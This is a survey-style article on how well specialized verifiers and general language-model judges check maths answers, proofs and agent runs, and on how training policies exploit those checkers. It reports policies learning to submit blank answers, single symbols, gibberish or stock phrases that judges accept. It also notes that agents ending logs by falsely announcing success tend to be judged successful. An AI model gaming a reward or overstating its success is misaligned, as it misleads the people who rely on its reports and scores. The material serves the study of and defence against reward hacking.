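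Li and colleagues did not test any frontier models. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared its own specialized verifiers with larger commercial models. The verifiers scored 85.0% with 3 billion parameters, 87.5% with 7 billion and 90.8% with 32 billion. GPT-4.1 scored 81.1%, DeepSeek-V3 79.1% and GPT-4o 76.4%. A general Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters scored only 57.9%.

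Experts reviewed 5,000 judgments and recorded why the wrong ones were wrong. The team then wrote examples of each common type of mistake to train the verifiers. One mistake is to accept any formula equivalent to the reference answer, even when the question asked for the simplest form. The team also had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite reference answers in equivalent notation. Together these additions raised the 7-billion-parameter verifier from 84.0% to 87.5%. Most of its lead over the general Qwen model therefore came from simpler training on labeled verdicts.

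Liu and colleagues' test put the general models Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 at a disadvantage because it consisted mainly of cases these models had judged inconsistently. Three Qwen2.5 models first judged more than 1.3 million answers, and the team discarded the cases on which they agreed. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the rest under several prompts. The team sent human annotators only the cases on which its verdicts still conflicted, and drew most of the test set from these. GPT-4.1 had no part in the selection, so its lower score is better evidence, although it had to give its verdict without reasoning first.

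Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested the same verifiers on a separate benchmark, also called *VerifyBench*. Its ordinary set has 2,000 answers, half of them correct. Its hard set has 1,000 answers on which five strong general models split three to two, and 709 of those answers are wrong. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | Ordinary set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (general) | 95.9 | 87.9 |
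| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| GPT-4o (general) | 93.2 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-8B (general) | 94.0 | 70.9 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 91.8 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3-4B (general) | 92.0 | 72.4 |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 90.0 | 84.6 |
| Rejecting every answer | 50.0 | 70.9 |

The general models were slightly better than specialized verifiers of similar size on ordinary answers, but 12 to 15 points worse on the hard set. The hard set favors strict checkers, since one that rejects everything would score 70.9%. A simple program that matches formulas by fixed rules scored 76.0% on it, above GPT-4o, but only 67.0% on the ordinary set. Some of the specialized verifiers' advantage may therefore come from rejecting answers more readily. Two of the five models used to select the hard cases were also Qwen3 models, which probably lowers the scores of smaller models in the same family.

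A small specialized verifier with a reference answer scores within a few points of much larger general models, and sometimes beats them. It can keep up because the reference answer already contains the hard part of the work.

### Finding the mistake in a proof

A proof has no short final answer to compare with a reference, and an unsolved problem has no reference answer. A program can check every line of a proof written in a formal language, but language models mostly write in ordinary prose.

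*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 80 recent problems from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions, and the researchers kept 200 of them, with 1,860 steps in all. Mathematicians, most of them with advanced degrees, spent more than 500 hours marking the steps. They marked a step correct only if it was true, properly justified and did not rely on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 42% of the steps were wrong, and only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were fully correct.

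Pandit and colleagues then ran 29 checkers on the solutions, without showing them the official ones. Let $p$ be the share of correct steps that a checker accepts and $q$ the share of wrong steps that it rejects. Two summary scores combine them:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{p+q}{2}, \qquad \text{balanced F1} = \frac{2pq}{p+q}.$$

A checker that accepts everything has $p = 1$ and $q = 0$. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing, but its balanced F1 is zero. The last column of the table is for a different task, in which the checker must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none.

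| | Steps: balanced accuracy | Steps: balanced F1 | First error: balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proprietary general judges** | | | |
| GPT-5 | 86.5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| **Open general judges** | | | |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.1 | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 75.2 | 70.9 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.3 | 53.5 | 34.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3 | 18.4 | 2.5 |
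| **Process reward models** | | | |
| UniversalPRM-7B | 64.2 | 60.3 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 57.6 | 42.4 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.8 | 35.5 | 37.3 |

Nearly all the weak general judges fail by accepting almost every step. Llama accepted about 98% of the correct steps ($p$) and caught about 10% of the wrong ones ($q$). These rates follow from its two scores, which imply that $p + q = 1.086$ and $pq = 0.100$. By the same calculation, GPT-5 caught at least 79% of the wrong steps.

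The mistakes that judges miss are often gaps in the argument. One solution from Gemini included the claim that two expressions were equal everywhere but showed this only at a single point. A general judge with 36 billion parameters accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

The process reward models did badly, although they are designed to score steps. The largest scores 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, an older and easier test, but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Pandit and colleagues point out that such models learn to predict whether a step could lead to the right final answer, which is usually short. A step can do that without proving anything. Most Hard2Verify problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer, so the models were tested on something they had not learned.

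However, specialized training roughly doubled Qwen2.5 models' scores at finding the first error. The two process reward models scored 32.5 and 37.3, while general Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes scored 16.0 and 16.4. Qwen3-8B, a later general model that reasons at length, matched the 7-billion-parameter specialist without special training to judge.

A checker's time to reason seems to matter more than its size. At high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b reached a balanced F1 of 70.9 on steps, while the 120-billion-parameter version reached only 61.5 at low effort. Taking a majority vote of up to 16 low-effort judgments from the smaller model barely improved on a single judgment. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a checker gains more from one slow pass than from many quick ones because the steps depend on one another.

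### Must a checker be able to solve the problem?

The general judges in Hard2Verify rank in roughly the same order for checking as for solving hard maths problems. Pandit and colleagues infer that a checker may need some minimum level of solving ability.

The gap between gpt-oss-120b and Qwen2.5-72B was much wider when they checked work without a reference answer. On Yan and colleagues' ordinary set, where checkers had a reference answer, the two models scored 95.9% and 92.4%, a difference of less than four points. On the steps in Hard2Verify, where they had none, their balanced accuracy was 78.1% and 56.0%, a difference of 22 points. The Hard2Verify questions were also harder, so the missing reference answer can't account for the whole change. But the results fit the idea that a reference answer makes up for a checker's weakness at solving problems.

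Pandit and colleagues also had GPT-5, Gemini and Claude check their own solutions. On most problems, each model correctly labeled a larger share of steps than it had correctly written. They conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving, so a checker may not need to be as capable as the model it judges.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. A model that accepted all of its own steps would agree with the human experts on exactly the steps it had got right, so its two rates would be equal. To score higher at checking than at solving, it only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones. The comparison also doesn't show how well a checker would do if it were much weaker than the solver. Claude, the weakest checker of the three, could not reliably find the errors in the other two models' solutions.

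### Smaller general models with better prompts

Newer small models come closer to the frontier. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four open models of 20 to 122 billion parameters. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, the models had to accept or reject olympiad proofs that other language models had written and human experts had graded. All six were general models, so the study is about size and general ability and can't show what training to judge would add.

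Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to 87.7% for Gemini. But the smaller models were much less consistent. Naik and colleagues ran each judgment three times and counted how often all three verdicts agreed, and the smaller models trailed by up to about 25%. If such a model supplied the reward in training, the same proof could receive a reward one time and not the next.

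The choice of prompt could matter more than the choice of model. One prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading led models to reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%.

A gap of about ten points is compatible with the low scores in Hard2Verify because the tasks are different. Naik and colleagues asked for one verdict on a whole proof. When Pandit and colleagues reduced their step labels to one verdict per solution, gpt-oss-20b also came close to GPT-5, with a balanced accuracy of 83.9% against 89.7%. It fell far behind (45.3 against 69.7) when it had to name the first error. A small model can often tell that a proof is flawed without being able to find the flaw. That may be enough to filter out bad proofs, but it is less useful for repairing them.

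The smaller models were again mainly too lenient. They accepted flawed proofs 13.3 points more often than the frontier models on average, but rejected correct proofs only 1.1 points more often. Naik and colleagues found that this happened in two ways. Sometimes the model repeated the faulty argument and approved it. At other times it supplied a missing argument itself and then judged the proof as though the proof had included it.

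Naik and colleagues suspected that the models had the necessary mathematical ability but that ordinary prompts failed to bring it out. They had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, write and refine prompts for gpt-oss-120b, using 140 flawed proofs. For nearly every proof, at least one of the twelve final prompts led the model to the right error. No single prompt did this, and the strictest found the error in 108 of the 140. One prompt uses the model's tendency to fill gaps by asking it to repair the proof, and to reject the proof if it needed any repair.

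Prompts this strict also reject many good proofs, so a second search looked for a balanced combination of prompts. In the final version, the model judges each proof twelve times, using eight different prompts, and accepts it if at least eight verdicts are favorable. On ProofBench, one of the study's three datasets, this raised the balanced accuracy of the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%, about level with the frontier models.

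Naik and colleagues' result is a little narrower than their conclusion that verifying proofs does not require frontier models. The small models made twelve calls per proof with tailored prompts, while the frontier models made one call with a standard prompt, and nobody tried the twelve-call method on them. The design also relied on frontier-level help. Claude Code wrote the prompts, and GPT-5 Mini, which could see correct solutions, described the errors to look for. All of that help came before deployment, so a small model can use the finished prompts on new proofs without it. The prompts also worked on models and datasets for which Claude Code had not tuned them.

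### Judging agents that use computers

Maths is unusual in that everything a checker needs is on the page. A checker judging an AI agent's computer work must use a few screenshots and a log of the agent's actions and reasoning to decide whether the agent did what the user asked. *OSReward* contains 1,019 recordings of such agents on websites, phones and desktop computers, and the agents failed in 57% of them. Three people labeled each recording, and senior reviewers settled disagreements.

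The benchmark paper tests 27 general judges and trains two specialized verifiers, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B, from general Qwen3.5 models. The table also covers a hard set of 284 recordings, chosen mostly because human annotators disagreed about them. All figures in the table are percentages.

| | All: balanced accuracy | All: failures caught | Hard set: balanced accuracy | Hard set: failures caught |
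|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.8 | 87.8 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.6 | 86.2 | 64.3 | 60.1 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.3 | 86.0 | 61.9 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 83.5 | 74.5 | 60.3 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.4 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 14.1 |

The specialized verifiers scored within about four points of the best general judges on the full set and trailed them by five to eight points on the hard set. They also cost far less. One pass over the full set cost $1.36 with OS-Shepherd-9B, $45 with GPT-5.5 and about $100 with Opus 4.8.

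Every general judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task as a success, which accounted for two-thirds of all errors. The judges rely heavily on the agent's own account of what it did. Removing the agent's actions and reasoning from the record lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judge saw shifted accuracy by less than half a point. An agent that ends its log by announcing success is therefore likely to be judged successful.

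Training reduced the models' tendency to accept runs more than it improved their ability to tell success from failure. On the hard set, OS-Shepherd-9B caught 57.6% of the failures, up from 14.1% for the untrained model. But the share of successful runs it accepted fell from 97.7% to 66.3%, so its balanced accuracy rose by only 6 points. This may still be a good trade for a reward model, because rewarding a false success teaches the agent to stop early and claim the job is done.

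OS-Shepherd's training labels came from strong general judges, and its developers kept only the recordings on which those judges almost all agreed. The small verifier is in effect a copy of their shared opinion that is cheaper to run. It also did well on three older benchmarks it had not trained on. On two of them it was among the best open judges, ahead of a general Qwen model about 44 times its size.

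### Getting more out of a general judge's scores

A general judge may be more capable than its verdicts suggest. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) gave checkers pairs of videos of robots attempting the same task and asked which robot had made more progress. A general Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters chose correctly 70.8% of the time when it wrote out a score for each video. RoboReward-8B, a specialized verifier trained on about 45,000 robot recordings, chose correctly 81.4% of the time.

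Kwok and colleagues then kept the general model and changed only how they read its scores. When a model writes a 4, it may have given 4 a probability of 60% and 5 a probability of 40%. For another video it may have given 4 a probability of 90% and 5 just 10%. The written scores tie, but the average scores are 4.4 and 4.1. With a 20-point scale and $K$ repeated judgments, the calculation is

$$R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{g=1}^{20} g \, p_k(g),$$

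where $p_k(g)$ is the probability of score $g$ in judgment $k$. With $K = 8$, the general model's accuracy rose to 87.4%, above every specialized verifier in the test.

The specialized verifiers did not use the method in that comparison. When Kwok and colleagues applied it to RoboReward-8B in a separate test, the model's average error against human ratings fell from 1.11 to 0.72. So specialized verifiers benefit too, and it isn't clear whether they or general judges would perform better if both used the method. The comparison does show that a badly designed scoring procedure can make a general judge look less capable than it is. The method requires access to token probabilities, which some providers of frontier models do not offer, although Kwok and colleagues describe a workaround.

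### Does specialization help large or small models more?

In OSReward, training to judge raised balanced accuracy on the full set by 6.9 points for the 9-billion-parameter model but by only 2.1 points for the 35-billion-parameter model. The larger model had less room to improve, and its effective size may not be greater than the smaller model's. Its full name, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, indicates that only about 3 billion of its parameters are active at a time.

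A study of legal questions suggests the opposite. Romano, Schwarz and Giofrè (2025), in *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks*, had Llama models answer multiple-choice questions several times and used reward models to pick the best attempt. All of the reward models were trained to judge, so specialization here means training on law. Their own 8-billion-parameter legal reward model was hardly better than general-domain reward models, but their 70-billion-parameter one was better on many of the tests. They conclude that specialization helps most at large scale.

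Their experiment can't quite establish this, because the legal model had 70 billion parameters and the largest general-domain model of the same type had only 27 billion. Either specialization or size could explain the legal model's lead. A fairer comparison is between two process reward models of nearly equal size. An 8-billion-parameter model trained in several fields, including law, consistently beat a 7-billion-parameter model trained only in maths. But a 72-billion-parameter maths model gave the largest gains of any process reward model when it guided the smaller Llama models through legal questions, so size can partly replace knowledge of the field.

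The gains were mostly small. With 16 attempts per question, the 70-billion-parameter legal verifier improved on a majority vote by 4.5% when a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, and by 1.2% when a 70-billion-parameter model did. The main exception was a law exam with 32 options per question, where votes spread across more answers and the most common one is less reliable. The verifier beat the vote by 10.2% on that exam, even when the largest Llama model wrote the answers.

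## Which is easier to fool with a worthless answer?

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that many checkers accept an empty response or a stray punctuation mark as correct, even though neither matches the reference answer the checker is given. They noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. A 7-billion-parameter policy was learning to answer questions, and the general judge Qwen2.5-72B rewarded every answer it marked as matching the reference. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. By the end, 94% of them were the same stock phrase, which introduces a solution without giving one. The judge still marked about 90% of the policy's answers correct.

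### Ten worthless answers

Zhao and colleagues then tried ten worthless answers on twelve checkers. Four of the answers were blank or a punctuation mark, and six were stock openings in four languages. They gave each one as the complete answer to about 18,000 questions from five test sets. The table gives false positive rates, the percentage of these answers that a checker accepted as correct. The last column gives each checker's highest rate for any one answer on any one test set. Zhao and colleagues built the first verifier in the table, Master-RM-7B, specifically to resist such answers.

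| | Mixed subjects | Competition maths (MATH) | Average of five sets | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Specialized verifiers** | | | | |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Multi-sub RM (7B) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| General-Verifier (1.5B) | 4.6 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| Omni-Judge | 19.6 | 23.4 | 14.3 | 54.1 |
| **General judges** | | | | |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7 | 25.6 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
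| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 22.1 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 17.5 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 78.7 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2 | 87.7 | 80.6 | 95.1 |

As a group, the specialized verifiers accepted fewer worthless answers than the general models, but one of them, Omni-Judge, accepted more than o1 or Claude. Results also varied widely by subject. Claude accepted 0.7% of the worthless answers on mixed subjects but 25.6% on MATH and 28.2% on AIME, a set of harder competition problems.

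If a checker supplies the reward in training, its worst case matters more than its average, because a policy needs to find only one worthless answer that the checker accepts. General-Verifier accepted worthless answers 9.7% of the time on average, but it accepted one stock phrase on 87.0% of AIME problems. Blocking the ten known worthless answers would not be enough, because GPT-4o also accepted slight rewordings of them, including one on half of the grade-school maths problems.

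### Teaching a verifier to reject them

Master-RM is Qwen2.5-7B trained on 180,000 examples. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* released 160,000 of them, each with a question, a reference answer, a model's answer and a verdict from Qwen2.5-72B. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples of worthless answers. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, which usually just restates the task, and labeled it incorrect. None of these sentences matched the ten test answers.

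The added examples did not make the verifier too strict. Its agreement with human judges, corrected for chance, was 0.90 out of a maximum of 1. Multi-sub RM, which has the same starting model and the same training data without the 20,000 added examples, scored 0.91.

Without training to judge, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6% of the worthless answers on average, while Multi-sub RM accepted 1.1% and Master-RM 0.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary training to judge rather than from the 20,000 added examples. Those examples made a clear difference only on a set of open-ended reasoning questions, where the rate fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the other four sets, Multi-sub RM already accepted 0.1% or less.

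Multi-sub RM was trained on verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B, which accepts 66.8% of the worthless answers. It did not inherit this weakness, probably because its training examples were real attempts at the questions, which the larger model judges reliably.

Zhao and colleagues tested Master-RM only on fixed answers and never as the reward in a training run, as *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, points out. Master-RM is also easier to fool with new worthless answers. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) tested large sets of newly found ones, and at least one fooled Master-RM on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the test set. Multi-sub RM was fooled about as often, so the 20,000 added examples gave almost no extra protection. The range for general judges was 69% to 100%, but Li and colleagues had found the answers with the help of general models, which puts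 those judges at a disadvantage.

General judges can also learn to reject worthless answers. Li and colleagues retrained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge on examples of such answers and used it as the reward in 20 training runs. None of the runs collapsed, whereas 8 of 20 had collapsed with the original judge. The repair was again incomplete, as Gupta and Joshi report that a new search still found answers that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

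### A more accurate verifier that a policy learned to exploit

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, training a model to judge made it much harder to fool. Huang, Zeng and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025).

Huang and colleagues began with programs that compare maths answers by fixed rules. When such a program accepts an answer, it is right more than 99% of the time, but on average it recognizes only 86% of correct answers. They therefore had a small language model re-examine every answer the program rejected. This recovers correct answers written in unusual forms, but it does not protect against worthless ones, because the program rejects those and passes them all to the model.

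The small model was a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. To improve it, Huang and colleagues had it judge answers to 1,000 problems several times and kept the judgments that agreed with GPT-4o. Training on about 20,000 of these raised its recall, the share of correct answers it recognizes, from 0.49 to 0.62. Its precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Both measures cover only answers that the program had rejected, so they are lower than they would be on ordinary answers.

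Huang and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with different verifiers as the second check. The table shows the policy's best results in percent. The two maths columns show averages over six tests, and the science column shows scores on graduate-level questions.

| Second check | Maths, first training set | Maths, second training set | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (program only) | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
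| 1.5B model before fine-tuning | 57.3 | not run | not run |
| 1.5B model after fine-tuning | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

The fine-tuned verifier was more accurate than the model it came from but produced a worse policy. In the first run, its rewards rose sharply after about 450 steps, while the same policy's scores from GPT-4o, the gold judge, kept falling. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol or a long string of gibberish. The two judges diverged in the same way after about 400 steps on the second maths set and about 200 on science. The science score ended slightly below the 36.4% that the policy had reached before this training.

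One of the verifier's written checks shows how a symbol could pass. The reference answer was 0.3, and the policy submitted a single symbol with no number. The verifier described the symbol as another way of writing 0.3, filled in the missing number itself and concluded that the answers were equivalent.

Huang and colleagues also tried 13 kinds of worthless answer on 471 problems, including symbols, gibberish, bare claims of being correct and instructions addressed to the judge. Fine-tuning had raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average false positive rate from 12.3% to 18.8%. The xVerify models, which give a verdict without reasoning, accepted only 0.1% of the worthless answers at 0.5 billion parameters and 0.4% at 3 billion. When the larger xVerify model served as the second check in a training run, its rewards never differed from GPT-4o's by more than 0.004, and the policy kept improving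 to the end.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The two studies conflict most on Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted 78.7% of the worthless answers on MATH in Zhao and colleagues' study but only 1.2% on maths problems in Huang and colleagues' study. The studies used different worthless answers, but also different prompts. Huang and colleagues showed their untrained judges only the reference answer and the answer to be judged, whereas Zhao and colleagues also included the question. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question, the model's acceptance rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 87.6% to zero on grade-school maths.

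Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own, overlooking the answer they are supposed to judge, as they had seen Claude Sonnet 4 do. Leaving out the question is an easy fix in maths, but it helped much less on open-ended reasoning questions (62.3% to 50.1%), where a judge may need the question to tell whether two answers agree.

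The difference in prompts also weakens one of Huang and colleagues' own comparisons. Their fine-tuned verifier saw the question, but the same model before fine-tuning did not, so some of the rise from 12.3% to 18.8% may come from the prompt. The policy did exploit the fine-tuned verifier, but fine-tuning may not be the only reason.

**Size.** With the question in the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B accepted far more worthless answers than Qwen2.5-7B. Without the question, the larger model did at least as well on all three maths sets. Huang and colleagues also found that larger general Qwen2.5 models did better, with the rate of accepted worthless answers falling from 6.2% at 1.5 billion parameters to 1.2% at 72 billion. But size is a poor guide across different kinds of model. The 0.5-billion-parameter xVerify beat every general judge in Huang and colleagues' tests, and Llama 3 did badly at both 8 and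 70 billion parameters in Zhao and colleagues'. A low false positive rate also doesn't show that a model is a good judge. The smallest Qwen2.5 model accepted the fewest worthless answers in its family, but its verdicts on real answers agreed with human judges hardly more often than chance.

On average, the specialized verifiers that give only a verdict (xVerify, Multi-sub RM and Master-RM) were each fooled about 1% of the time or less. Those that write more than a verdict were fooled between 7.7% and 18.8% of the time. Huang and colleagues argue that written reasoning gives a worthless answer more opportunity to mislead the verifier, as happened with the symbol and 0.3.

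However, answering only yes or no does not protect a model that has not been trained to judge. Under that restriction in Zhao and colleagues' main test, Llama 3 70B still accepted 80.6% of the worthless answers. Letting general judges reason and take a majority vote of five raised the average acceptance rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4% but lowered it for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%. On open-ended tasks, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) favors judges that reason, because policies exploited the ones that did not. The verifiers that answer only yes or no were also trained on different data from the others, so the format alone may not explain their resistance.

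Master-RM and Multi-sub RM differ in little besides their training data, so they provide the cleanest comparison in either study of training with and without negative examples. The benefit of negative examples is real but narrow. Their absence can't explain why Huang and colleagues' verifier was so easy to exploit, because Multi-sub RM also learned only from real attempts and resisted worthless answers well.

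**Kind of specialization.** Training a model to solve maths problems made it a worse judge of worthless answers. Huang and colleagues tested general Qwen2.5 models and maths-specialized versions of the same sizes, with these average false positive rates in percent:

| | General | Specialized in maths |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6.2 | 23.7 |
| 7 billion | 3.7 | 22.8 |
| 72 billion | 1.2 | 12.0 |

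The prompt did not include the question, so the maths models can't have been solving it instead of judging the answer. Whatever the cause, knowing a subject and being trained to judge have opposite effects here, so it matters which one "specialized" means.

### Scalar models and polished nonsense

A scalar reward model writes no text, so an answer cannot mislead its written reasoning. But it can still overrate an answer that merely looks good, and it usually has no reference answer to compare against. To measure this, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, built RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 pairs of a sound answer and a flawed one, covering 13 kinds of flaw. For the professional questions, mostly on law and compliance, two attorneys prepared the sound answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each one at about the same length with a single defect, such as a made-up authority or a missing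 caveat. The other pairs come from LLMBar, the older benchmark of polished wrong answers.

Eight scalar models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters scored the sound answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The smallest model did worst, but the largest, at 79.9%, did worse than models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The averages again hide large weaknesses. When the defect was a missing caveat, one 3-billion-parameter model scored the sound answer higher only 21.4% of the time. Liu and colleagues did not test any general judges, so these results don't show which kind of checker is easier to fool.

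HARVE itself is a way of repairing a scalar model without retraining it. The model's last layer computes a score $r = w^\top h$, where $h$ is a list of numbers representing the answer and $w$ is a list of weights. For each kind of flaw to be corrected, Liu and colleagues take the pairs that the model gets wrong and average the difference between $h$ for the flawed answer and $h$ for the sound one. This gives a direction that the model wrongly rewards. They then reduce the weights along all such directions:

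$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w,$$

where $P$ projects onto the space that the directions span and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose $h$ has just two entries, soundness and confident tone, and the weights $w$ are $(2, 1)$. A sound answer with $h = (3, 1)$ scores 7, and a flawed but confident one with $h = (2, 4)$ scores 8. Their $h$ vectors differ by $(-1, 3)$, and the part of $w$ that lies along this difference is $(-0.1, 0.3)$. Subtracting that part once gives weights of $(2.1, 0.7)$, and both answers score 7. Subtracting it 1.25 times ($\alpha = 1.25$) gives weights of $(2.125, 0.625)$, and the sound answer scores 7 while the flawed one scores 6.75. Liu and colleagues chose an $\alpha$ above 1 for all eight models.

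The method raised the preference for sound answers by an average of 21.1 percentage points on the targeted kinds of flaw, 13.7 points more than the better of two fine-tuning methods. Results on other kinds of flaw changed less and fell slightly for three models. Average accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, rose by 2.4 points, but Liu and colleagues took RM-Bench results into account when choosing $\alpha$, so this isn't independent confirmation. The method requires access to a model's weights and examples of each flaw. Nobody has trained a policy against one of the edited models, so it isn't clear whether the policy would find another flaw.

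### Judges from 2026

Newer models have replaced most of the general judges in these studies, and nobody seems to have repeated the tests on the frontier models of late 2026. But *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) includes two open general models released that year. The study tested 14 kinds of worthless answer to 471 maths problems, without showing these two judges the questions.

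Qwen3.8-27B accepted each kind of worthless answer on at most 1.5% of the problems, and the smaller xVerify model accepted each on at most 0.4%. Qwen3.6-35B also rejected almost everything, except for one single-symbol answer, which it accepted on 84.7% of problems. Its average acceptance rate over all 14 kinds was still only about 6%. Newer general judges can therefore come close to the best small verifiers, but one generation may still have a serious weakness that another lacks.

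Whether a policy exploits a weakness also depends on how often it happens to produce the right worthless answer. Lyu and colleagues combine the two factors in a quantity they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f,$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per training step (256 in their runs), $p$ is the share of the policy's answers that are of this kind and $f$ is the judge's false positive rate for it. If a policy gives one worthless answer 4% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, about six of them earn a reward at each step. Another that the judge accepts 90% of the time, but that the policy gives only 0.3% of the time, earns a reward less than once per step.

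The policy almost never gave worthless answers naturally, so Lyu and colleagues first trained it to produce them occasionally. In 12 of their 36 main training runs, the policy went on to exploit the judge. The first worthless answer it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs but the highest false positive rate in only 6.

This helps explain why Huang and colleagues' policy did not exploit their 1.5-billion-parameter verifier before it was fine-tuned, even though the verifier accepted 12.3% of worthless answers. The policy may rarely have produced the ones the verifier would accept. When Lyu and colleagues made such answers more common, their policy exploited the original verifier in one of three runs on hard problems and the fine-tuned version in all three, but it never exploited xVerify.

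No exploitation occurred on easy problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the answers, each accepted answer gets a push of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

Early in training, the judges accepted about 20% of answers on hard problems and about 64% on easy ones. At these rates, an accepted answer gets a push of about 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. When the judge accepts a worthless answer, training therefore reinforces it much more strongly on problems that the policy can seldom solve.

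## What happens when a model is trained against its checker?

A policy can exploit a normal-looking wrong answer just as well as an obviously worthless one if the checker overrates it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a language model answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" many times, and a small reward model picked the best attempt. From ten attempts it picked "A sponge". From 100 it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge. A much larger reward model, which stood in for the truth, scored the sponge 0.48 and the tornado −0.34, so choosing from more attempts had produced a worse answer.

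### Why does optimization find errors that a fixed test misses?

A fixed test measures how often a checker is right about a sample of answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets the checker's highest score, and the checker is otherwise perfect. A test on 500 random answers has a 61% chance of containing no such answer, in which case the checker scores 100%. Picking the highest-scoring of 10 answers selects a bad one about 1% of the time. That rises to 63% with 1,000 answers and nearly 100% with 10,000. The checker's accuracy hasn't changed, but searching for high scores favors the answers it overrates most.

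Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because it can turn a rare error into a common one. Fixing that error may not be enough. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their training runs with a rule that rejected one kind of worthless answer, as a developer might after discovering it, and in all four the policy exploited a different kind. In some other runs, the policy switched without such a rule. Once one kind of worthless answer fills most of a group of answers, it no longer scores above the group's average, and another kind that the judge accepts more often can replace it.

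Training also leads the policy to produce answers unlike those the checker learned from. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a reward model may learn to reward length itself if longer answers were always better in its training data. The policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data, and at some point the extra length stops improving them. A test that uses the same kind of data can't reveal this error because it contains no answers that long.

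### The overoptimization law

Gao and colleagues measured how far they could optimize a policy before this kind of error outweighed the benefit. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, known as a gold judge, whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold judge labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels, then optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold judge.

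They measured the distance between the optimized policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$ by the KL divergence:

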